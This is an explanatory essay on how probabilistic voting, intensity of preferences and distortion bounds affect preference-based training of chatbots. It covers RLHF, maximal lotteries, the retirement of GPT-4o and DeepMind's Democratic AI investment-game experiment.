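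Companies may also want loyal users for stability. Bonomi (2024) studies parties that value each extra bit of power less than the last, so they prefer a steady share to a gamble on a large one. These parties take different positions to secure loyal supporters, who protect them against swings in popularity. A company that depends on steady subscription income might do the same. A developer choosing between two versions of its own chatbot has no such motive, because it keeps its users whichever version wins.

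### How the result depends on the form of the uncertainty

Whether rivals maximise average welfare depends on how voters' benefits affect their votes. Coughlin and Nitzan (1981), in *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima*, assumed that the probability of a vote depends on the ratio of the benefits a voter gets from each position. In the two-candidate form that Duggan describes, voter i chooses x over y with probability u_i(x) / (u_i(x) + u_i(y)), where u_i(x) is the voter's benefit from x. Rivals then converge on the position that maximises the product of everyone's benefits, which economists call Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash, who used it in a theory of bargaining.

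Neglecting one group lowers the product of the groups' benefits much more than it lowers their sum. Suppose version X gives three equal groups benefits of 9, 9 and 1, while version Y gives each of them 5. X has the higher sum (19 against 15), but Y has the higher product (125 against 81). If votes depend on the difference between benefits and β is 0.1, X wins with 53.3% of the expected vote. If votes depend on the ratio between benefits, Y wins with 51.6%, because the third group chooses it five times out of six.

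Duggan shows that the two results are the same theorem. Taking the logarithm of each benefit turns ratios into differences and the product into a sum. If all we observe is how often people choose each version, we can't tell whether a voter's benefit is u with one form of noise or log u with another. Which one we assume changes what "average welfare" means, but the rivals converge on the same version either way.

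The theorem requires every voter to be equally likely to be exactly unbiased between the rivals, which fixes how one person's benefits compare with another's. Duggan sees no special moral basis for that comparison, and so calls the position a "utilitarian point" rather than a welfare optimum. McKelvey and Patty make a similar point about their own model. By giving every voter the same distribution of random likes and dislikes, they implicitly decide how much each voter counts. If a restless user and a patient one lose equally from a bad chatbot but the restless one clicks more carelessly, the restless user's loss will count for less in the vote.

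The source of the uncertainty matters even more than the shape of the curve. Suppose users always pick the version closer to what they want, but what they want varies from day to day. Duggan shows that, on a single scale, rivals seeking votes then converge on the median of the pooled distribution of users' ideal points. If each of the seven users' ideal points is equally likely to be anywhere within one step of its usual place, that median is still 4.

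Asking the user at 10 to compare versions at 4 and 4.1 many times could show whether the user's wishes vary or the user makes errors. If the wishes vary by up to a step but the choices are free of error, the user will pick 4.1 every time. If the user makes errors and β is 0.1, the user will pick 4.1 only about 53% of the time. People can seldom tell two nearly identical chatbots apart, so the second pattern, which leads to average welfare, seems more likely for small updates.

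## How majority voting treats minorities with strong preferences

Only uncertain votes carry some information about how much people care. When everyone votes with certainty, a majority that barely prefers one version can impose it on a minority that badly wants another. The political scientist Robert Dahl posed this problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), where he imagined a bare majority that slightly prefers one policy and a minority almost as large that very strongly prefers its rival. *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) quotes his view that probably nobody would want majority rule in every situation.

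Kendall and Carey illustrate the problem with two couples choosing how to spend an evening. Three of the four people don't much mind, but the fourth is exhausted and wants only to sit and chat. Some theorists would let him have his way, because that seems fairer and is less likely to cause a quarrel. Kendall and Carey also cite Henry Mayo, who conceded that it would defy common sense for a lukewarm majority of one to overrule passionate dissenters, but thought this would not happen, except perhaps with alienated or permanent minorities. Kendall and Carey reject the idea that strong preferences should win just because they are strong, and worry more about whether a system that ignores them can remain stable and keep people's cooperation.

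### Sixty users against forty

Suppose a developer tests a change to a chatbot on 100 users. The change makes 60 of them better off by 1 unit each and the other 40 worse off by 5 units each. If everyone votes for the version that is better for them, the change wins 60 to 40. It also lowers total welfare by 140 units, because the majority gains 60 and the minority loses 200.

Under probabilistic voting, the result depends on choice sharpness, β.

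| β | Chance that a user who gains votes for the change | Chance that a user who loses votes for it | Expected votes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 38% | 46.6 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 8% | 40.4 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.7% | 44.1 |
| 1.6 | 83% | under 0.1% | 49.9 |
| 3 | 95% | under 0.1% | 57.2 |

The change loses until β reaches about 1.6. At a β of 0.5, minority voters already vote against it almost every time, while majority voters still often vote against it by mistake. As β rises further, the minority's vote can hardly grow, but the majority makes fewer mistakes. The change wins once each of the 60 majority voters supports it five times out of six, which gives it 50 votes.

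When β is above about 1.6, the change wins regardless of how much the minority loses, even if the 40 users each lose 50 instead of 5. At lower values, the minority was protected because enough of the majority voted against the change by mistake.

Smaller minorities have even less protection. Suppose the change benefits 90 users by 1 each and harms the other ten by 20 each. The total harm of 200 again exceeds the total benefit of 90, but the change wins once β exceeds about 0.22. The ten users have only ten votes, so a slight lean among the other 90 is enough to outvote them.

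### Why one comparison per person hides intensity

If each user makes only one comparison, a developer cannot work out the users' benefits from the votes, even if they know β, because very different populations can produce the same result.

At a β of 1, the change gets about 44% of the expected vote. Another population of 100 users could have 20 who gain 5 each from a change and 80 who lose about 0.83 each. That change would also get about 44%, but it would raise total welfare by about 33. More votes would only measure the 44% more precisely, so the developer could never tell from them which population is voting.

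Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist whenever a person's chance of voting for a version is not a linear function of the difference in benefit. If it were linear, the average benefit could be calculated from the vote share. The actual curve flattens as the difference grows, so vote shares understate strong preferences.

Asking the same user many times would solve much of the problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that enough comparisons from one person would reveal how strongly that person prefers one answer to another. Datasets for training chatbots rarely allow this. They often don't record who made each comparison, so a developer can't analyse one person's choices together.

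One way around the difficulty depends on a strong assumption. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) describe each answer by a list of numerical features and assume that a voter's benefit is a weighted sum of them. They also assume that every voter's weights have the same overall size. One comparison per voter is then enough to find the answer with the highest average benefit, if the developer can choose the comparisons and has enough voters.

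The method asks different people about different trade-offs. Some might choose between a cautious answer and a short one, and others between answers that trade caution for brevity at a different rate. The rates at which votes change show how much weight people give each feature. But the method gives everyone's weights the same overall size, so it rules out users who have more at stake than others, such as somebody who relies on a chatbot for medical advice when most people use it for jokes.

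### How much welfare a voting method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measured the damage with a quantity called distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare of what a voting method selects. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the benefit they could have had.

In their model, each version gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1. A user's choices follow the probabilistic formula, with the same β for everyone. If each user makes one comparison and there are many versions, no method can guarantee a distortion below

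(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This comes to 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5 and 5.00 when β is 10. The largest stake in the 60–40 example is 5, so that example's β is five times as large on the scale used here. The harmful change therefore starts to win at a β of about 8 on this scale, where the formula gives 4.00.

The proof constructs a population whose votes contain no useful information. Suppose β is 5 and there are 100 versions. About 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from version A and nothing from the others. The remaining 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. A's few keen supporters exactly balance its many mild opponents, so A ties with every other version at 50%. The other 99 versions also tie with one another because every user is indifferent between them.

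Version A gives an average benefit of 0.20, two and a half times the 0.08 from each other version. But every contest is a tie, so a voting method can only pick at random, and it will choose another version 99 times out of 100. Reducing the majority's benefit, and adjusting the group sizes to keep the ties, raises the ratio to the 2.53 in the formula.

A maximal lottery, the random mixture of versions that no other mixture beats on average, achieves the lowest possible distortion in this model. The argument has four steps:

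1. For any user, the chance of choosing x over y exceeds one half by at most β × (L × u(x) − ℓ × u(y)). Here u is the user's benefit, L = 1/4 is the slope of the choice curve at zero, and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β is its average slope between zero and β.
2. This limit is linear in the two benefits, so it also holds for averages over all users.
3. The lottery never loses on average, so it gets at least half the vote against the version with the highest average welfare.
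4. Therefore L times the lottery's average welfare is at least ℓ times the best average welfare. The distortion is at most L/ℓ, which is the formula above.

The Borda rule, which standard training on human preferences follows under ideal conditions, has a weaker guarantee. It compares two versions by how each does against all the other candidates, so the proof of its guarantee has to use the inequality twice, which squares the factor.

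| β | Maximal lottery | Upper limit for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The Borda rule's worst-case distortion is between the values in the two columns. Gölz and colleagues proved that for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the distortion of a maximal lottery. If voters choose with certainty, the Borda rule's distortion has no limit, and the same is true of any method that always elects a Condorcet winner. For example, 51 users who each get a tiny benefit can outvote 49 users who would each get a benefit of 1, and the distortion grows without limit as the majority's benefit shrinks.

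A maximal lottery limits the loss in average benefit but may not protect a particular minority. The 60–40 example has only two versions, so once β passes 1.6 the lottery always picks the harmful change. Suppose the old version gives each minority user a benefit of 5 and the majority nothing, while the new one gives each majority user 1 and the minority nothing. The average benefit falls from 2 to 0.6, a ratio of 3.3, which is within the limit of 4.00 even though the 40 minority users lose their entire benefit.

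Gölz and colleagues also apply their results to leaderboards such as Arena, which rank models with the same formula as standard reward models. In the worst case, the top model could give users much less benefit on average than a lower-ranked one, and some ways of choosing which models to compare could make the gap unlimited. These results show what is possible, not that Arena's current ranking has a gap of that size.

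### When training data and the model don't match

Gölz and colleagues found that the usual penalty for moving a chatbot too far from its starting point can make the distortion of standard RLHF grow exponentially with β. The distortion of Nash learning, which trains a chatbot against rival policies, stays at the lowest possible level.

Their example has three answers, A, B and C. Suppose β is 10 and there are 10,000 users. All but two of them get a benefit of 1 from C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. The other two get a benefit of 1 from B and nothing from A or C. A is then about 500 times better than B on average, and it would beat B with 73% of the vote.

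But suppose C appears in the training comparisons about 22,000 times as often as A or B. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on their results against C. Both nearly always lose to C, but B wins 0.025% of the time and A only 0.022%, because B's two supporters always vote for B, while A's many mild supporters almost never prefer A to C. The reward model therefore scores B above A.

This would do no harm if the chatbot could learn to give C. But if its starting version almost never gives C and the penalty keeps it close to that version, it has to choose between A and B, and it picks B. A minority of two then gets its way and the other 9,998 are worse off, so errors in this kind of training don't always favour the majority.

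In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, replied with *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. For a form of RLHF that limits how extreme scores can be, they find that the distortion in a representative case grows roughly with β times the logarithm of the mismatch. With no mismatch, RLHF performs within a constant factor of the best possible method.

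The reply is convincing about the exponential loss, since the example works only if C is 22,000 times as common as its rivals in the data and almost absent from the model's own answers. A developer can avoid such extremes by collecting comparisons of the current model's answers instead of reusing old comparisons. But the unavoidable loss remains even when the data match the model's answers. At a β of 10, even the best method may deliver only a fifth of the achievable welfare, and RLHF may fall short of that by the constant factor.

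How serious this problem is depends on β. If raters' choices are as noisy as β = 1 implies, the best method loses at most about 8% of what was possible, and even the Borda rule can't do much worse. The danger grows as raters become more reliable. If a developer trains raters to apply their preferences more consistently, the data will show more clearly which answer each rater prefers but reveal less about how much they care.

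### How intense minorities win elections

The theory so far suggests that minorities should nearly always lose when voters know what they want. In politics they often win. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, polls found that 90% of Americans supported wider background checks for gun buyers. The Senate nevertheless failed to pass them in April 2013. (The Senate's requirement of 60 votes out of 100 also helped to block the measure.)

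In *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019) attribute such results to voters having only one vote for a whole bundle of issues. Most people who support background checks choose a senator for other reasons. In 2017 Gallup polls, fewer than 2% of respondents named gun control as the country's most important problem. But many opponents of gun control vote on that issue alone.

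Suppose 900 of a state's 1,000 voters want background checks on gun buyers but vote based on the economy, and they divide equally between two candidates. The other 100 oppose background checks and vote only on that issue. If one candidate opposes background checks and the other supports them, the candidate who opposes them wins by 550 votes to 450, even though 90% of voters disagree with that position. If another 100 voters cared only about passing background checks, the two groups' votes would cancel out.

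Bouton and colleagues tested this idea on US senators. Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so at any time some senators are close to an election and others are years away. If single-issue voters matter, senators who disagree with them should vote with them as their election approaches.

As elections approached, senators became more likely to vote with a committed minority on two of the three issues in the study. Democrats became more likely to vote for gun rights, and Republicans for environmental protection. On each of these issues, one side has a committed minority and the other has no equally strong group. Abortion has committed minorities of similar strength on both sides, and approaching elections had no effect on how senators voted on it.

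Senators did not change their votes if they were retiring, held safe seats, or came from states where the committed minority was very small or very large, which also fits the explanation. A very small group can't threaten a seat, and a very large one can presumably keep a senator voting its way for the whole term.

Bouton and colleagues consider money a less likely explanation because lobbying spending on guns was only about 2% of what the finance or health industries spent, and on the environment about 3.5%. The study can't rule out that campaign workers or other organised help made some of the difference, but it does show that committed minorities get the most response from politicians when those politicians need their votes.

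A new version of a chatbot is also a bundle of changes that a user has to accept or reject together. It may be more cautious, faster and better at coding than the old one. Somebody who can't work with the extra caution will vote on that alone, while users who slightly like it may vote on speed or coding.

If these other differences vary from user to user, they affect the vote about caution much as a low β does. If they reduce β to 1 in the 60–40 example, the harmful change loses with 44% of the expected vote. A developer might respond by testing the change with everything else held the same, which could raise β to 3. The change would then win with 57%. Testing it this way measures the majority's preference more accurately, but gives less weight to what the minority would lose.

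Unequal turnout has a similar effect. If everyone who votes in the example always chooses the version they prefer, the change loses when the minority is more than one and a half times as likely to vote as the majority. Suppose 10% of the users who gain rate the chatbot, compared with 30% of those who lose. The change then gets 6 votes for and 12 against. People with more at stake are more likely to vote, but so are people with more free time or a habit of complaining, and a count of ratings doesn't show which of them voted.

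### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o is a useful test of these ideas. The ChatGPT model drew criticism for flattery in April 2025. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 that August, but restored access for paying subscribers after many users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

When it announced that retirement, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because of clear feedback from some Plus and Pro subscribers. They had said they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. OpenAI did not describe these users as a majority.

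The old model's return therefore looks like the gun-control case. A minority cared enough to complain, and users content with GPT-5 had no reason to campaign against letting others keep the old model. The protesters were also paying customers who could cancel, so OpenAI may have been responding to the risk of losing revenue as well as to the strength of their feelings.

The later retirement looks more like a decision made by simply counting users. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI justified it by low usage, with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o on a given day. This figure probably understates demand among the people who had a choice, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. ChatGPT also has hundreds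 of millions of users, so 0.1% of them is hundreds of thousands of people.

A usage figure also gives the same weight to somebody who idly picks GPT-4o from a menu as to somebody who depends on it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who went to the trouble of making their own replacements before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. They had some means to do so because OpenAI kept it available to software developers afterwards.

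OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is only a partial test of majority voting, because the company never put it to a vote and had other reasons to drop an old model, including the burden of maintaining it. But protest kept the model available to the minority who wanted it for about six more months, which a count of users would not have done. Keeping it longer may not have been good for the people most attached to it, since a strong preference for a flattering chatbot does not prove that its flattery helps.

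### Votes that people can save or buy

Dahl doubted that any voting system could deal with differences in how strongly voters care. Wikisum's *Dahl*, an archived set of student notes, quotes his conclusion that "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules." According to these notes, he thought shared values protected American minorities better than the courts or the Senate did. Several voting systems still try to give more weight to people who care more.

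Storable votes let people save votes from one decision to use on another. Suppose a developer will make five decisions about a chatbot and gives every user five votes to divide among them. In the 60–40 example, each of the 40 users could put all five votes against the harmful change. If the other 60 users cast one vote on each decision, the change loses by 200 votes to 60. The 40 users then have no votes left for the other four decisions.

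If they expect the minority to do this, each of the 60 majority members can put four votes on the change and win by 240 to 200, leaving only one vote each for everything else. That is worth doing unless they care more about the other decisions. The votes therefore reflect how much each person cares about one issue relative to the others, but they don't show whether the minority cares more in total than the majority.

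In quadratic voting, voters buy votes with credits, and the total price is the square of the number of votes. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and five cost 25. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so voters should keep buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to them. A voter with five times as much at stake should buy about five times as many votes.

In the 60–40 example, if each member of the majority buys one vote, each member of the minority buys about five. The change loses by about 200 votes to 60, which matches the total loss and gain. A price proportional to the number of votes would work less well, because anyone who found the first vote worth buying would keep buying until their budget ran out.

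This result holds only if people value credits equally and have similar beliefs about how likely a vote is to change the outcome. If the credits are money, rich users can buy more votes with less sacrifice. If they are tokens, people need other decisions to spend them on. Anonymous accounts are a more serious problem for AI companies. One account can buy five votes for 25 credits, but a person who spreads the same credits over 25 accounts can buy 25 votes.

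### Asking richer questions

A developer can also learn how strongly people prefer an answer by having each person compare the same answers twice, on separate occasions. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between two answers, while another population is split evenly between people who love the first and people who love the second. If each person compares the answers only once, both populations produce a tie. When they compare them again, the indifferent people change their choice about half the time, while the people with strong preferences almost never do.

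Ge and colleagues prove that, in their model, one comparison per voter cannot reveal how unequally an answer's benefits are spread, but two can reveal the whole distribution of voters' preferences. A developer could then look for an answer with a slightly lower average benefit that doesn't leave some users very badly off. This only works if the developer keeps each person's comparisons together. Gölz and colleagues show that methods such as the Borda rule and maximal lotteries have the same worst-case loss however many comparisons each person makes, because they pool everyone's comparisons.

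In Ge and colleagues' model, a single graded question can replace two comparisons. The developer asks which answer a person prefers and whether that preference is strong. Ge and colleagues note that many existing datasets already contain this information. Halpern and colleagues mention two other sources: people's choice of the best of three answers and the time they take to choose.

These signals are useful only to the extent that what people do reflects how much they care. Suppose a developer counts a strong preference as three votes. In the 60–40 example, the change would lose by 120 votes to 60 if everyone answered honestly. But if the majority also claimed strong preferences, the change would pass by 180 to 120. People give up nothing by saying they care a lot, whereas using a stored vote leaves them with fewer for later decisions. Slow answers may reflect careful reading as well as a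 close decision. Kendall and Carey likewise doubted that polls asking how strongly people agree with something measure the kind of intensity that matters in politics.

### Giving minorities a veto

A minority veto does not require measuring how strong preferences are. In its simplest form, a challenger must win by a wide margin. If the developer requires 61% of the vote, the harmful change fails. But this rule protects whichever version is already in use, even one that harms the minority.

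A proportional veto lets each group rule out a share of the candidates that roughly matches its share of the voters. In one version of the rule, the number of candidates a group can block is the largest whole number strictly below its share of the voters times the number of candidates. With two candidates, the 40 users can block none, because 0.4 × 2 is 0.8. The 60 users can block one, so the result is the same as under majority rule.

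With three candidates, the minority can block one. Suppose the candidates are the old version, a change that harms the minority, and a compromise that gives the majority most of the benefit and does the minority little harm. The minority blocks the harmful change, the majority blocks the old version, and the compromise wins. A developer who wants this protection to work has to offer several versions at once, because testing one challenger at a time leaves the minority with nothing to bargain over.

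The developer's control over the candidates remains a weakness. With ten candidates, the 40 users can block three, so a developer who enters four near-copies of the harmful version ensures that at least one survives the minority's veto. The rule also gives a minority whose members each lose 0.1 the same power as one whose members each lose 5, so it may block changes that would do much more good than harm.

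### Different versions for different groups

The conflict in the 60–40 example disappears if the developer gives the change only to the users who want it. Total welfare then rises by 60 instead of falling by 140. Restoring GPT-4o for subscribers was a crude version of this, since those who disliked GPT-5 could choose the old model while everyone else kept the new one.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a method that uses one comparison per user to learn what different groups want. A company might form the groups from account settings, custom instructions or saved information about users. The groups can overlap, so one person might be a student, a programmer and a Spanish speaker. Training a separate model for every combination of ten such traits could require 1,024 models, each with little data. The method instead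 trains one policy that takes all of a person's groups into account.

With enough data, the policy limits every group's distortion to the same factor that Gölz and colleagues proved unavoidable for the population as a whole. Each group's loss is measured against the single mixture of answers that is best for that group. The guarantee is much stronger when a group's members want the same thing. If nearly all of them share a favourite answer, and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

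Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison for each person and measured welfare using ratings held out of the training data. For the worst-off group, the average distortion was 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, whose policy treated everyone alike. This means that the best single choice for that group would have been 8% better than what it got from the new method and 28% better than what it got from Nash learning.

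These losses are much smaller than the theory allows at high β, and the results suggest that knowing people's groups can remove most of the remaining loss. But choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the answers a chatbot can give, and the comparisons were simulated from ratings rather than taken from people's actual choices. A second experiment, on six answers to one question, used ratings generated by a language model, so it is weaker evidence about human disagreement.

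The method can't protect a minority that the developer can't identify. If the groups are unrelated to what people want, the unavoidable factor stays the same. Small groups also need more data. To reach a given accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users, the developer needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as for one that makes up 10%.

Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. A company can let each user choose how formal a chatbot sounds. But people also disagree about whether it should help write malicious software, and those who fear the consequences gain little from a setting that makes it refuse only their own requests.

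## An AI trained to win votes in an investment game

In the 60–40 example, the 40 users could only vote. A minority is in a stronger position if the majority also needs its cooperation, and an experiment at the AI company DeepMind shows how. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained an AI system to share out the proceeds of an investment game in the way that would win the most votes from the players. New players then voted between this system and its rivals.

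Each game had four players and lasted ten rounds. In each round, one rich player received 10 coins, and the other three each received 2, 4, 6 or 8, depending on the setting. In a fifth setting, everyone received 10. The players chose how many coins to keep and how many to pay into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them.

The study compared the AI system with three simple rules. The equal-split rule gives everyone a quarter of the fund. The proportional rule gives each player 1.6 times what that player paid in. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their own coins that each player paid in. The table shows what each rule would pay in one round.

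| Player | Coins received | Coins paid in | Equal split | Proportional | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Poorer 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Poorer 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Poorer 3 | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules have weaknesses. Under the equal split, a player who pays in a coin gets only 0.4 coins back, so players are tempted to pay nothing and benefit from what others contribute. In a first experiment, contributions under this rule fell from round to round. They rose under the proportional rule, but that rule preserves the gap between rich and poor.

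Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon learned to pay in more, but the rich player did not, and paid in less when the others were poorer. This may be because the rich player could lose money by paying in. If the poorer players have 2 coins each and everyone pays in everything, the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6 and each player gets 6.4, which is less than the 10 coins the rich player could have kept. When everyone pays in everything, the rich player comes out ahead only if the others have more than 5 coins each.

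### Training on simulated votes

Training with live players would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers built simulated ones. They trained neural networks on records of earlier games to predict how much a person would pay in next. The simulated players voted probabilistically, with a choice sharpness of 1.4. To calculate a player's benefit from a rule, the researchers divided the player's payout in each round by the coins the player had received that round, then added up the results over the game.

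Someone with 2 coins a round who gets an extra 0.2 coins each round gains 1 on this measure and votes for the better rule 80% of the time. Someone with 10 coins a round needs an extra coin each round to be as likely to vote for it. Training a system on such votes therefore encourages it to favour the poor, because an extra coin wins more support from them.

The researchers chose this measure because it had best predicted people's votes in pilot games. It later helped predict votes in all four match-ups against rivals, although the plain number of coins also mattered in two of them. They report that the system learned similar policies across a wide range of values for choice sharpness.

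The AI system was itself a neural network. Its inputs were the amounts each player had received and paid in that round, and its output was each player's share of the fund. It had no memory of earlier rounds, which made its policy easier to describe. Training adjusted the network 10,000 times to raise its expected number of votes, using 2,048 simulated votes each time.

In training, the AI always competed against the liberal egalitarian rule. The researchers chose this rule through a tournament among a family of rules that includes all three simple ones. With simulated voters, it beat every other rule they entered, though it won the closest contest with only 50.6% of the vote. They found no cycles. Majority votes on how to divide a fixed sum do produce cycles, but in this game a rule that takes everything from one player soon leaves less to divide. Uncertain votes probably also help prevent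 cycles.

### How people voted

The human players played ten rounds under the AI system and ten under one rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The published article reports that the AI system won 66.2% of votes against the equal split, 60.8% against the proportional rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. A preprint of the study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), gives the votes for each setting.

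| Coins for each poorer player | Against equal split | Against proportional | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 (everyone equal) | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% |

These counts differ slightly from the headline figures, but not enough to change who won. Against the equal split, 513 votes out of 776 is 66.1%. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the votes across all settings add up to 951 out of 1,768, or 53.8%, whereas the article gives 951 out of 1,744.

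The breakdown matters more for the contest under high inequality. The article combines the two most unequal settings, where the AI system got 47.4% of the vote, and finds no reliable difference from the liberal egalitarian rule. But the system got 51.8% when the poorer players had 4 coins and only 43.5% when they had 2. Simulated voters had given it 51.3% in the 2-coin setting. Chance would seldom produce so large a defeat if every vote were independent, but the votes within a group were not independent because its players had shared the same games.

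The system's overall win over the liberal egalitarian rule also depends heavily on the games in which everyone had 10 coins. Across the four unequal settings, it got 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9%. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by some of the same researchers, says that when players had equal amounts, the system overcompensated them for contributing, presumably so that they would learn sooner that contributing paid. So the experiment is good evidence that training on votes can beat an equal split or a proportional rule, but weak evidence that it improved on the best simple rule when players were unequal.

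The researchers also tested the system against human referees. They spent up to an hour training each of 61 former players for the role and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The poorer players had 4 coins each in these games. The AI system got 62.4% of the votes according to the published article and 63.3% according to the preprint. The preprint's figure is based on 219 votes, including some from games that not every player finished. In the games that everyone finished, the system got 62.2%.

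### What the system converged on

The AI system mostly followed the liberal egalitarian principle, paying players according to the share of their coins they put in. Its main departure was to give almost nothing back to players who put in less than about half their coins. The human referees were more lenient with the rich player and gave too little to poorer players who had put in most of their coins.

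A second project reached much the same policy without using the liberal egalitarian rule as an opponent. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) began with a random rule. Groups of people played two games under it and voted for the one they preferred. The rule was the same in both, so the games differed only in how people happened to play, but the votes still showed which outcomes they liked. The researchers used these data to build simulated players, and trained the system by having it compete with a copy of itself for the simulated players' votes. They then collected new human games under the improved rule and repeated the cycle, seven times in all.

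This is close to the loop in which a developer builds each version from the last winner. In simulated votes, later versions beat earlier ones by shrinking margins, until further training brought no real gain. Later versions also penalized players more for giving little. When the poorer players had 8 coins each and paid in 2, a rich player who paid in nothing got about 17% of the fund under the fourth version and 6% under the seventh.

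The final version won 54.3% of human votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. So two training methods led to similar policies, although mostly the same team designed both and used the same game.

### Why favouring the majority lost votes

The poorer players had three of the four votes, so the obvious way to win was to take from the rich player and pay the other three. One variant of the system learned to do this, neglecting the rich player and paying mainly the poorer ones. The researchers had trained it with simulated players who adjusted their contributions to raise their own earnings, instead of players who imitated people.

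When people chose between the two systems, 57.2% voted for the original. Under the variant, the rich player quickly stopped paying in, so the fund shrank and even the poorer players were worse off.

Suppose the three poorer players have 2 coins each and pay in all of them. If the rich player pays in nothing, the fund grows to 9.6 coins, and the poorer players can have 3.2 each. If the rich player also pays in everything, the fund grows to 25.6. The rule can then give the rich player 11 coins, one more than that player could have kept, and split the remaining 57% of the fund among the poorer players. They get about 4.9 coins each, which is more than they would get from the whole of the smaller fund.

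This is consistent with the median voter theorem, since the median voter in these games is one of the poorer players. The rule that gives the poor the largest share is not the one that benefits that voter most.

The evidence from earnings is stronger than the evidence from votes. Groups earned much more under the original system, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the original won only 55.4% of the votes when the poorer players had 2 coins and 51.4% when they had 4, compared with about 66% when they had 6 or 8. The variant lost most narrowly when the rich player held the largest share of the coins. When everyone had 10 coins, the two systems did about equally well.

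### A minority with something to withhold

The rich player was protected from the majority because the others needed that player's coins and could not take them by force, not because the system was trained to be fair to that player. A minority has the same protection wherever a majority depends on its voluntary cooperation, but the protection is limited. In the example with 2 coins, a selfish rich player would cooperate under a rule that left them barely better off than keeping 10 coins, and the majority could keep nearly all of the gain.

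A poor minority would have much less protection. Suppose three players have 10 coins each and the fourth has 2. The three can pay in everything and get 16 coins each without the fourth player. The fourth player's 2 coins would add 3.2 to the fund. If the others returned 2 of those 3.2 coins, they would gain only 0.4 each, so they would lose very little by voting for a rule that paid the fourth player nothing.

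The experiment never tested a minority like this. Koster and colleagues say they chose their settings to resemble real incomes, where the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, and that this makes the "tyranny of the majority" less acute in their game. They warn that wider use of their method could favour a majority over a minority. One remedy they suggest is to change what the system maximises, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. In the preprint, they add that there are no straightforward solutions. Oliver Hauser, one of the researchers, called the approach "only a prototype" in the University of Exeter's *'Democratic AI' makes more favoured economic policy decisions* (2022).

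Chatbot subscribers, like those who wanted GPT-4o back, can stop paying, but people who only have to live with a system's decisions have no subscription to cancel.

### How close the experiment was to majority selection

The players tried both systems for ten rounds before voting, so they had time to see the fund shrink. If they had voted after one round, the variant that paid three of the four players generously might have won. Chatbot users who compare only a few answers are closer to players voting after one round.

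The stakes were also small. Players earned up to £8 for a session of 20 to 30 minutes, and the researchers assigned wealth at random. People might vote differently about money they had worked for or needed to live on. All the players came from online recruitment platforms in the UK and the US.

The training rewarded the number of votes rather than winning the election. Suppose one rule has a 90% chance of getting each of the three poorer players' votes and no chance of getting the rich player's, while another has a 70% chance with all four. The second rule gets more votes on average (2.8 against 2.7), but if a coin toss settles ties, the first wins 85% of elections and the second 78%. Training the system to win elections would have given it less incentive to seek the rich player's vote.

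After the vote, the players went on to a short bonus game run by one of the two systems, which was chosen at random in proportion to the group's votes rather than by majority. A system with three votes out of four had a 75% chance of running it. This probably made little difference to how people voted, since with two options it is best to vote honestly under either method.

### Later work

The same group has since moved towards richer ways of representing people. *Deep mechanism design* concedes that training on votes captures only a limited form of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leaders. It also warns that people might change their behaviour to influence a system if they know it will be trained on what they do.

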